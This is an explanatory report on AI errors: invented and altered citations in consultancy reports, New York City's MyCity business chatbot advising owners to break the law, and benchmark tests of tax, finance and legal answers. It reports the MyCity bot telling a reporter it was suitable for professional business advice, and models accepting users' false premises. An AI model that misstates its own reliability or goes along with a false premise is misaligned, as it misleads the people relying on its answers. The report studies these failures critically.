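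The details of the tables fit this explanation. In 11 of the 14 unsupported cases, the stated objection is that the source doesn't describe AI agents or predates them. One source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, refers to human agents. At least five of the altered titles also contain "AI" where the original titles don't. For example, "Introducing Scintilla", about a Walmart data product, became "AI Analytics with Scintilla". A tool that wrote each reference to suit its own summary, instead of copying the title from the page, would produce this pattern.

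However, nobody has published the request or named the tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed. A marketing team that had to produce a page for every country could have padded a press release without help from AI. GPTZero replies that people would not paraphrase titles so consistently, or so often mistake a story's subject for its author.

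Deloitte's errors may have arisen in a different order, with the authors writing sentences first and then using AI to find references for them. The phrase "traceability gaps" suggests this, and so does Deloitte Canada's account. An AI tool used this way is given a finished claim and has to produce something that looks like its source. GPTZero saw the same habit in academic papers, where many authors used AI mainly for the reference list and the text showed little sign of it.

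### What the firms admitted

| Report | The firm's account | What outsiders concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | AI tools probably contributed to the citation errors; staff did not follow review processes | Rudge: the authors cited work they had not read |
| Deloitte, Canada | Staff used AI for a few citations only | The Independent: invented papers also supported cost-effectiveness conclusions |
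| EY Canada | Withdrew the report and began a review | GPTZero: AI wrote much of the text |
| KPMG | Withdrew the report and began an investigation | GPTZero: an AI research tool produced the cases and nobody checked them |
| PwC Middle East | Is updating "a limited number" of citations | GPTZero: AI probably wrote all of the Citizen Pulse report |
| Accenture | Human error, with "no evidence" of AI | GPTZero: all 31 flagged citations are hallucinations |

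Only the two Deloitte firms have acknowledged that AI contributed to the faulty citations. For the other firms, the evidence of AI use is indirect and varies in strength. A link in one PwC footnote carries a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, which is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find the source, but not that ChatGPT wrote the sentence. Scores from AI-text detectors are weaker evidence because critics have often faulted these tools for false positives (Fortune, 2026).

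Several firms replied that the errors did no real damage. Deloitte wrote that its corrections to the Australian report "in no way" affected the findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was intact. That could be true if the recommendations came from inspecting code, since deleting a nonexistent book wouldn't change them. But then the book was never evidence, and citing it misled readers about how much support the text had. Rudge called such references "tokens of legitimacy". The defence is weaker for the court quotation, because the review measured the software against the law. It is weaker still for the Newfoundland report, because an estimate of cost-effectiveness can't be more reliable than the studies it uses.

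EY told the Financial Times that its report had no connection with work for any client, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. EY's clients therefore needn't suspect their own reports on this ground alone. But firms publish such free reports to attract customers, and The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes PwC's as designed to drum up consulting work. A company deciding whether to buy AI agents might well have relied on KPMG's case studies, and the false claims were the substance of those studies.

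The Decoder reported that PwC promised to update a limited number of citations. That is a fair response to four fake references, but it doesn't address the claim that four governments use Citizen Pulse.

GPTZero also has a commercial interest, because it ends its investigations by advertising its own citation checker. Its counts depend on a broad definition. It calls a reference a "vibe citation" if generative AI probably produced it, with signs such as an invented author, a mixture of two real sources or a paraphrased title. Counting only nonexistent sources would remove all 28 of KPMG's altered citations, because GPTZero lists a possible match for each. EY's count would fall much less, since the McKinsey and Gartner reports that EY cites don't exist.

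The cause is hard to determine from the errors alone. Accenture denied that AI was responsible but declined to explain how it had ruled this out. Tech Times also quotes the computer scientist Toby Murray, who had warned months earlier that reviewers were treating minor reference errors as hallucinations, although ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar make mistakes too.

This has little effect on the second KPMG table, because anyone can open a press release and check whether it supports a claim about AI agents, no matter who garbled its title. But the investigations can't show how common such errors are, because GPTZero searched for suspicious reports and published what it found.

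### Checking a citation

A reader can catch most of these errors by opening each source and checking that it supports the sentence. GPTZero's tool can help find the sources by searching the web and academic databases for each cited work. The company told Fortune that the tool is more than 99% accurate, but it also flags genuine works that it can't find online, so a person has to review the results. GPTZero relied on its expert to check whether the sources supported the sentences.

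Checking only that sources exist would have worked badly on the KPMG report. An editor who kept the five accurate citations and deleted the rest would have kept four claims that their sources didn't fully support and deleted 11 that were supported. One of the four, which UBS called factually incorrect, cited a real article about UBS by its correct title. Five accurate citations are too few to conclude that accurate citations are less reliable in general, but the report does show that a source with a correct title may not support the claim.

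Comparing who did what, where, when and how much in a claim with the same details in its source can catch errors that a search for the source's title would miss. The Verbund claim has the wrong company, Accenture's cocoa claim has the wrong continent, and PwC's claim about China has the wrong quantity. The source for the JR East claim is too old. EY wrote in one place that loyalty fraud had risen 89% since 2019, but the source it named elsewhere put that rise between 2018 and 2019.

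Sometimes a source takes its claim from another source, and the reader has to check that one too. GPTZero traced EY's nonexistent McKinsey report to a blog post from six months earlier, which lists the same title. A reader who checked only the blog post would have found the $200 billion figure attributed to McKinsey, and would have had to look for the McKinsey report itself to discover that it doesn't exist.

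Checking all 45 of KPMG's citations would take about a working day at ten minutes each. Someone who knows the subject can work faster, as Rudge's discovery shows. The firms already had rules for this, but rules offer no protection if nobody follows them under a deadline. KPMG told the Financial Times that its guidelines require staff to validate content and verify sources, and Deloitte apologized for its staff skipping review steps.

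Citation checking also misses claims that have no citation. Elsewhere in its report, KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates has a mobile chatbot called Sara that can change passengers' flights. GPTZero found that Sara is a robot assistant introduced in 2023 and can't change bookings. People who opened the cited sources found errors that the authors had missed, but these incidents weren't a controlled test, and nobody measured how many errors a routine check would leave behind.

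### How false claims spread

Well-known firms' websites rank high in search results, and other writers tend to trust them. According to GPTZero, more than 60 Australian newspapers carried a *Canberra Times* article that referred to EY's loyalty report. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report. Some repeated its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, which KPMG attributed to its own research. In a KPMG survey of chief executives published the same month, the figure for what looks like the same question was 71%. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but readers who see only the 55% figure wouldn't know there is a discrepancy.

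Chatbots that search the web can find these reports and repeat their false claims. When GPTZero's investigators asked how long companies take to detect loyalty fraud, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all cited the EY report. In other tests, chatbots repeated claims from KPMG's report and one of PwC's. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls these "second-hand hallucinations". A model that repeats such a claim has found a real page and may have summarised it correctly, so it hasn't invented anything, and its citation is genuine.

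Invented references are also becoming more common outside consulting. Raconteur cites a *Lancet* study in which the share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026, to about 57 in every 10,000. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* analysis by Naddaf and Quill, suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI.

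Once a claim has spread, finding it in several places is no longer a reliable way to confirm it. The same figure may appear in a newspaper, a trade magazine and a chatbot's answer because all three trace back to one report. The firm can withdraw that report, as EY and KPMG did, but copies of the claim stay online. A reader who follows one back to its source may then find a dead link, with no sign of whether the report was withdrawn or the page simply expired.

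## New York City's chatbot for business owners

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that works from official documents. Five months later, journalists found that an owner who followed some of its answers would break the law. These errors occurred even though the chatbot had the right text available, which ought to make it more reliable than the tools that probably garbled the consultancies' sources.

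The bot belonged to MyCity, a website for the city's services. The NYC Mayor's Office announced its launch as a pilot in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). It offered owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, on topics including how to avoid violations and fines. The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and used a language model from OpenAI. To prevent misinformation, the city had the bot retrieve information only from Department of Small Business Services material, according to Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023).

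### Four wrong answers

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, and The City, a local news outlet, tested the bot together. They published the results on 29 March 2024 in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*.

Quartz quotes the chatbot as saying, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." But the city has banned discrimination by lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance, since 2008, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. Any other landlord who turned applicants away on the bot's advice would have risked discrimination complaints.

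The bot correctly told one Markup reporter that landlords must accept housing vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, it gave all ten the wrong answer. An owner who asked twice to check would probably have seen the same false answer both times. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ, would usually have missed this error too.

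When asked "Can I make my store cashless?", the bot replied, "Yes, you can make your store cashless in New York City", according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out 'dangerously inaccurate' information*. The answer was wrong because the city council had passed a law in 2020 requiring businesses to accept cash, so that they couldn't shut out customers without bank accounts.

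The reporters also asked whether employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and the bot answered that they could. The law forbids this, although employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. If an owner had followed this advice, the workers could have claimed the money back.

In early April 2024, the bot also still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the city's minimum had risen to $16 that year, as Allen reported in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. A café that paid six full-time workers the lower rate would have underpaid them by a total of $240 a week, or more than $12,000 a year.

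Other people soon found more errors. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, which gives legal help to tenants, got an answer that landlords could lawfully lock out a tenant. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reports one answer that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and another that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat if it told customers.

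These tests don't give an error rate, because the testers chose their own questions and published the failures. The city replied that the bot had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers", but didn't give a rate either.

### How a bot with official documents can misstate the law

Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, explained how such bots work in an interview that Nieman Lab republished. Software cuts the documents into paragraphs and turns each paragraph into a set of numbers. When a user asks a question, the software uses the numbers to find relevant paragraphs, then sends those paragraphs and the question to the model.

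The city never published a diagnosis of the errors, and neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Reuters' questions about the cause, so every explanation below is an inference.

The search may have fetched the wrong page. In Brick Underground's *We asked NYC's chatbot our real estate questions* (2024), Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia, named this as a common cause of chatbot errors. Or the right page may not have been in the collection, which seems likely for the voucher question. In its written response to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025), the city's technology office described the bot's original material as guidance on opening and running a small business, local taxes, registration, licensing and training programmes, with no mention of housing law.

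A model can also misread the right page, for example by missing an exception or confusing two similar rules. It could easily misinterpret a rule that lets employers count tips towards the minimum wage as permission to keep the tips.

The model may also rely on general knowledge from training instead of the supplied text, since nothing in the word-by-word process forces it to prefer a city web page. In many parts of the United States, shops can refuse cash and landlords can refuse vouchers, so an answer that is right for much of the country is wrong for New York. Text written before 2024 would also give the old minimum wage. This can't explain every error, because the bot also suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices, and a federal rule forbids that nationwide.

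Soma suspected a more basic fault. The bot got so many simple questions wrong that he couldn't imagine the documents "were actually loaded". He built a similar bot himself, and it correctly answered some of the questions that the city's bot had failed. His demonstration shows that the method can work when the right document is available. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in New York, because a bot with no housing law in its collection would fail the voucher question even if every document had loaded properly. (The next section covers tests that measure how accurate retrieval systems are.)

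### The city's defence

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He argued that developers have to put technology into a real environment to fix its problems. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an online map service that had serious faults early on and later improved.

The press reports did lead to changes, which partly supports this argument. But the city could have found most of these errors privately by having a few employment and housing lawyers question the bot for an afternoon. In a public pilot, the testers are owners who came for help, and they may not learn that an answer about tips was wrong until a worker complains. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

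The city also pointed to its warnings. At first, a small note stated that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", on a page that also described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". After the investigation, the city labelled the bot "a beta product" and told users to double-check its answers and not to use them "as legal or professional advice".

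The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* quotes the bot's reply when a reporter then asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice: "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Presumably the city had put the notice on the web page but not in the text the model received.

### What a disclaimer can do

The bot was meant to save owners from searching 2,000 pages or paying for advice, but an owner who follows the disclaimer still has to do one or the other. Andrew Rigie, who heads the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a restaurant and bar association, told Reuters that having to ask his lawyers whether an answer is correct "defeats the purpose".

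A general disclaimer also doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. A confidence rating on each answer would be more useful, provided the model was well calibrated.

Disclaimers can work better when answers are quick to check. If every answer linked to the page that stated the rule, an owner could use the bot as a search tool and read the rule there. The city told users to verify answers through the links, but The Markup found that the bot often didn't supply any. Links also help less when the answer is that no rule exists, such as the bot's claims that no regulations required businesses to accept cash or to tell staff about schedule changes. Cities don't publish lists of laws they don't have, so the owner would have to search for the rule that the bot left out.

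The disclaimer was therefore reasonable for questions such as where to find a licence application, because the owner would soon notice a mistake. For questions such as whether an employer may keep tips, it mainly shifted the job of finding errors from the city to the owner, who was least able to do it.

### Fewer false answers, and fewer answers

The city also changed the bot. On 11 April 2024, Brick Underground, a property website, asked it whether landlords had to accept vouchers, and it replied that it didn't know. It also declined to answer any of the 13 questions the site had collected from renters. On ten more general questions about landlords' duties, it gave two correct answers and one that was partly wrong. In that answer, it said the minimum indoor temperature overnight was 55°F and applied only when the temperature outside was below 40°F. The actual minimum is 62°F, whatever the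 weather.

citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) records the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, explaining that September that the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4 and added controls on the bot's responses. In October a council member asked how much the errors had fallen. The official who answered couldn't give a figure, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

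In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published the audit of MyCity. The technology office claimed that the bot was over 95% accurate, with "nearly zero hallucinations", and that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses. The comptroller found that 71% of the feedback was negative.

Users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. Those 50 negative ratings amount to 71% of all ratings, or about 2.3% of the number of questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and an owner who has just received a plausible false answer has no reason to complain.

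The auditors also disputed the 95% figure. They found that the technology office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. With questions asked as the denominator, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Those rates still depend on the office's own judgement of which answers were accurate. Its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some.

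By this time the bot often failed to answer at all. The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered, and the bot had left 23 unanswered, including who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about business waste, the bot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the identical question. It gave no useful answer about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors changed the phrase to "5 year old kid". That sensitivity to wording would fit a search step that sometimes misses the right page. City officials attributed the inconsistency to the nature of generative AI.

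Other public chatbots avoid some of these problems by using preset answers. New York's Department of Youth and Community Development has used one since 2020, and it handles an average of 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026). Preset answers can go out of date, and the bot can't help with questions that nobody anticipated. But staff can check each answer before anyone reads it, and correct it once for everybody.

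### The decision to end the bot

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January about the city's $12 billion budget gap, he said the city could save money by cutting the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost "around half a million dollars". A member of his transition team had read the investigation and suggested the cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

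Mamdani acknowledged that half a million dollars wouldn't close the gap, and presented the bot as an example of careless spending. Its total cost is uncertain. Building the bot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, but The Markup couldn't establish how much the city spent running it. The $100 million in the comptroller's audit is for all of MyCity. By 4 February the city had taken the bot down and replaced it with a notice that its "beta test has ended". The technology office had told the auditors months earlier that it had no plans to move the bot out of beta testing.

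### Who is liable for wrong official advice

No court appears to have ruled on advice from the MyCity bot, and nobody knows whether any owner acted on its false answers. The closest decided case involves Air Canada, which had to refund a customer in 2024 after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. Kevin Kim, then New York's commissioner for small business services, said of the incident, "That can't happen to government," at a panel that March, shortly before The Markup published its findings.

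The Air Canada ruling doesn't settle what would happen in New York. The airline had misdescribed its own terms and could compensate the customer by paying the refund, but New York's bot misdescribed duties that owners have towards other people. A worker whose employer keeps the tips has lost the money whatever the employer read on a city website, so the worker would normally claim against the employer.

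No court has decided whether the employer could then recover the loss from the city or use the bot's answer to reduce a penalty. The city would probably cite the disclaimer, which told owners not to treat the answers as legal advice, while the employer could cite the launch announcement, which offered trusted information on how to avoid fines. Until a court decides, owners should assume that they bear the risk of following such advice.

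In October 2026, New York City proposed rules for companies' customer service bots, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Companies would have to let customers speak to a person, and their systems could not repeatedly give irrelevant or incorrect information. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. The proposal covers companies that do business in the city, so it presumably wouldn't have applied to the city's own chatbot.

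## Tests of tax, finance and legal answers

Testers can measure an error rate by fixing the questions in advance and marking every answer. The journalists who exposed New York's chatbot did not do this, but several groups now have, for everyday money questions, complete US tax returns, corporate tax research and legal research.

### The £25,000 allowance

Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools in September 2025. Its specialists, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with 64% for ChatGPT, the most widely used. These scores are not the share of answers that were right, since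 a well-organised wrong answer could still earn marks for clarity.

One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account in which savings and investments grow tax-free, and the most a person could pay into ISAs in a tax year was £20,000. Laughlin reported in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

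The question is about investments and mentions the allowance only in passing. A model that accepts the £25,000 figure then just has to divide it between cash and funds to suit the saver, and nothing in that task brings up the limit again. Everything the answer says about the funds may be sound, but a saver who follows it could pay in £5,000 more than the tax rules permit, even if the answer never states a rule.

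Models should treat a user's claims as a good adviser would, accepting the client's account of their own business but checking their account of the law. The bakery's owner knew that the oven was full, and no outside source could have corrected them. A tax allowance is public and the same for everyone, so an adviser can check what the client says about it.

Meta AI had the lowest overall score but caught this error, which ChatGPT and Copilot missed. One answer from each tool is not enough to estimate how often it accepts false premises.

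Other answers gave a rule without its conditions. A voluntary code run by Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, lets customers leave a broadband contract without penalty if the service is too slow. Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) told users they could leave any contract this way, although the code covers only the providers that signed it. ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but the law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, and British tourists don't need one.

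In a smaller 2026 follow-up, Which? asked the free versions of five chatbots 15 questions about personal finance. Accuracy marks ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had stopped applying in October 2024. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three of the chatbots gave information irrelevant to a British customer.

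Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different results when OpenAI tested it with search switched on. Google's objection is a good reason not to rank the chatbots by these scores. It matters less for the individual errors, because readers can check facts such as tax rates themselves.

### One wrong line in a tax return

A complete tax return requires a model to apply dozens of rules in order. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) had four models compute 51 federal returns for invented American taxpayers. Their employer, the tax software company Column Tax, supplied expert-made test cases and has a commercial interest in a finding that such software is still necessary. Each model received every fact it needed and filled in the lines of Form 1040, the main personal return. A return passed only if every line they checked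 was correct to the dollar.

In one case, the taxpayer was a head of household (broadly, an unmarried person who supports a relative) with a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 worked out the tax from the percentage brackets:

$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789

The arithmetic is correct, but people with taxable incomes below $100,000 must use an official table that groups incomes into bands. The entry for $26,000 to $26,050 is $2,792, which is the tax on an income in the middle of the band. The $3 difference made the tax line wrong, so the return was wrong too.

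That mistake wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know roughly what they owe. When Bock and colleagues counted lines within $5 of the right figure as correct, the best model's score rose from 32% to 52%.

Another taxpayer had an income of $28,125 and had received a subsidy for health insurance premiums, which depends on income as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong year's poverty level, $15,060 instead of $14,580, so it put the taxpayer at 187% of the poverty level instead of 193%. The model also mixed up the lines of the insurance form. On the correct return, the taxpayer repays $69 of the subsidy. That amount is carried from the insurance form to a second schedule and then to line 17 of the main return, so the model's return was wrong from line 17 onwards.

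Mistakes about eligibility can change the result by much larger amounts. Models consistently failed on parts of the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which both have complicated conditions. The Child Tax Credit was worth up to $2,000 a child in 2024. A model that wrongly treats a child as ineligible omits the whole credit for that child, which changes the final bill or refund even if the arithmetic is correct.

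The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns. If errors had been independent across lines, a return with 20 checked lines would have been entirely correct less than 2% of the time. The errors must therefore have clustered in some returns, where one early mistake made many later lines wrong, while other returns had no errors.

### Newer scores, and models that write a program

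In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on TaxCalcBench cases for tax year 2025. They also had models translate the tax forms and instructions into a program that calculated the returns. The table shows the share of returns with no errors. The rows for tax year 2024 are the original results from Bock and colleagues.

| Model | Tax year | Model alone | With web search | Program, one attempt | Program after debugging |
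|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 | 32% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2024 | 27% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2024 | 26% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2024 | 23% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2025 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% |

The rise from 32% to 40% for models working alone doesn't measure progress, because the tax rules changed between the two years. The columns may not cover exactly the same returns either. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51, but the program scores for 2025 are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 returns, and the other 2025 scores suggest 50. A different number of returns can't explain the gap between 38% and 95%. For tax year 2024, GPT-6's first program got all 51 returns right.

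A program helps because the model has to get each rule right only once, and the computer then applies it the same way every time. In Han and colleagues' method, each box on a form becomes a small function. They run the functions on practice returns with known answers, compare every box, and have the model rewrite only the functions whose results don't match. Then they freeze the program and test it on returns the model has never seen. For the older GPT-5.5, this raised the score from 17.5% to 95%, while ordinary debugging reached 37.5%. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did better with ordinary debugging.

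The drawback is that a wrong rule in a program affects everyone it applies to. GPT-5.5's program for tax year 2024 miscalculated the refund line, so every return with a refund failed and the program scored 35%.

A perfect score on these returns also doesn't guarantee a correct result for an unusual taxpayer. The test returns used about 73% of the program's branches, the points where it follows one rule or another. Han and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen boxes from Opus 5.5's program with a reference program and proved 43 of them equivalent. Six of the other seven differed because of errors by Opus. The seventh differed because of an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

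Answer keys in other tests contain mistakes too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected 27 of the 300 answers in the tax part of the RuleArena benchmark. Those corrections alone could change a model's score by up to nine percentage points, so a small lead on such a test may be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Models do much better at estimating a single figure than at preparing a whole tax return. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), models estimate individual tax and benefit amounts for 100 American households, and by the end of September GPT-6 Sol had an exact-match score of 95%. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, models prepare whole returns for tax year 2025 using official guidance. The best of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got every key field right on 64% of returns.

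### Corporate tax research

Business owners are more likely to ask a chatbot the kinds of questions in Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) than to have it complete a personal return box by box. About 60% of the questions concern federal corporate income tax, and the rest cover areas such as partnerships, state taxes and employment tax. Vals AI, which tests and ranks models, gave 18 models up to three hours for each of 193 questions. The models could search the web, look up statutes and regulations by citation, read documents and use a calculator.

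Tax professionals listed the points that a complete answer to each question must cover, about 24 on average, and gave each point a weight. Another model marked the answers against these lists. Missing a compulsory point scores zero for the whole question. Otherwise,

score = share of weighted points earned × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of cited sources that are real and authoritative)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.6%, but it covered every point on only 49.2% of the questions, and no other model did better. Vals AI found that the typical answer earned most of its points but omitted at least one. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers and covered every point on 20.7% of the questions.

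Some omissions matter much more than others. One sample question is about how New York and California treat a tax credit that a partnership passes to a partner, and whether the state refunds any excess. Fable scored 91%, losing marks for omitting a statutory citation and a category of owner who can't claim the credit. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those did not explain how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one business, which someone with shares in two partnerships would need to know.

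Searching more didn't necessarily improve a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol used its tools 113 times per question, mostly to search the web and read, and scored 68%. The three leading models used theirs 41 to 49 times and relied most on looking up the law by citation.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Vals AI's citation check can detect invented sources, but not real sources that don't support the claim, a problem KPMG's report showed. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) measured both problems in commercial legal research tools. Its results are dated because it tested products from early 2024, but it remains a useful test of retrieval as a safeguard.

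The tools were LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Each fetched documents from its company's legal library before answering. LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to each tool and registered them in advance, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones caused errors. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on place or time, 30 were about simple facts and 22 had a false premise. Legal experts marked the answers by hand. When another marker independently marked a sample again, the final labels matched 85% of the time.

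An answer was *incorrect* if it contained a false statement. It was *misgrounded* if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Both kinds counted as hallucinations. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

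| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it gave so many incomplete answers. About 45% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, roughly the same as for Westlaw and more than twice the 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake.

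Many of the errors came from misreading a genuine case. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the judgment that struck it down. Lexis+ AI also offered a real case by another judge when asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. That citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense because the link worked.

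### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Magesh and colleagues had tested the wrong product. They had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of guides and checklists and was not designed for research into cases and statutes.

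LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also criticized the study for quoting a Thomson Reuters executive as saying that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", without acknowledging that he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which the study hadn't tested.

Both criticisms were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that tool. It then provided access, and the researchers reran the same questions in late May. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool the company had recommended hallucinated about twice as often as the one it had called unsuitable.

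Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which it said reflected how customers use it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). A tool that hallucinates on a third of questions can't be 90% accurate on the same ones, so the company must have used easier questions or more lenient marking. Some of the Stanford questions were deliberately awkward, but hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, including ones from bar exam preparation.

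### Five causes of wrong answers about rules

Most errors in these tests have one of five causes. The example of outdated information below comes from Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, in which ChatGPT gave an old limit for the scheme that protects savers when a bank fails.

| Cause | What the model did | Correct position | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | ChatGPT gave £85,000 as the limit for protected savings | £120,000 since 1 December 2025 | A current official page |
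| Wrong jurisdiction | ChatGPT and Gemini gave a 60- to 180-day look-back period for medical conditions | UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years | Naming the country in the question |
| Missed exception | Meta AI said customers could leave any slow broadband contract | Only contracts with providers that signed the code | Reading who the rule covers |
| False premise accepted | ChatGPT advised on a £25,000 ISA allowance | The allowance was £20,000 | Checking the user's figure |
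| Arithmetic | Claude Sonnet 4 gave 85% of $1,987 as $1,690 | $1,689 | A calculator |

The arithmetic error cost one dollar. Most of the apparent arithmetic errors in the tax returns are correct calculations that use the wrong number or method, as with the tax brackets and the poverty level, so a calculator would not have prevented them.

An answer can also have more than one cause of error. New York's chatbot gave a minimum wage that was out of date locally but still correct in some other places. The misread court cases need a separate category because the tool found the right document but misreported it.

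### What search and calculation tools leave unsolved

Search brings large but uneven gains. In the tests by Han and colleagues, it raised GPT-6's share of correct returns by 28 percentage points, Opus 5.5's by 24 and Fable 5.1's by only 8. In DAPLab's test, access to official tax documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 points.

The legal texts given to a model have to be complete, because a statute can be genuine and current and still leave out an amount that the calculation needs. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) used US tax records from 2013 to 2022 to test tax programs that a model wrote from different sets of legal texts. Programs written with no legal text were right to within a dollar 97.0% of the time. The figure fell to 95.0% when the model received only the statute, and rose to 97.3% when it also received the Revenue Procedure,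 an official notice that updates many tax amounts each year. Nearly all of that rise came from 84 returns with alternative minimum tax due, a second calculation that can raise the bill for some taxpayers.

Retrieval can help with false premises because a document may contradict the user. In the 2024 study, the legal tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. But the marking was more generous for these questions, since a tool also got credit for refusing to answer if it mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

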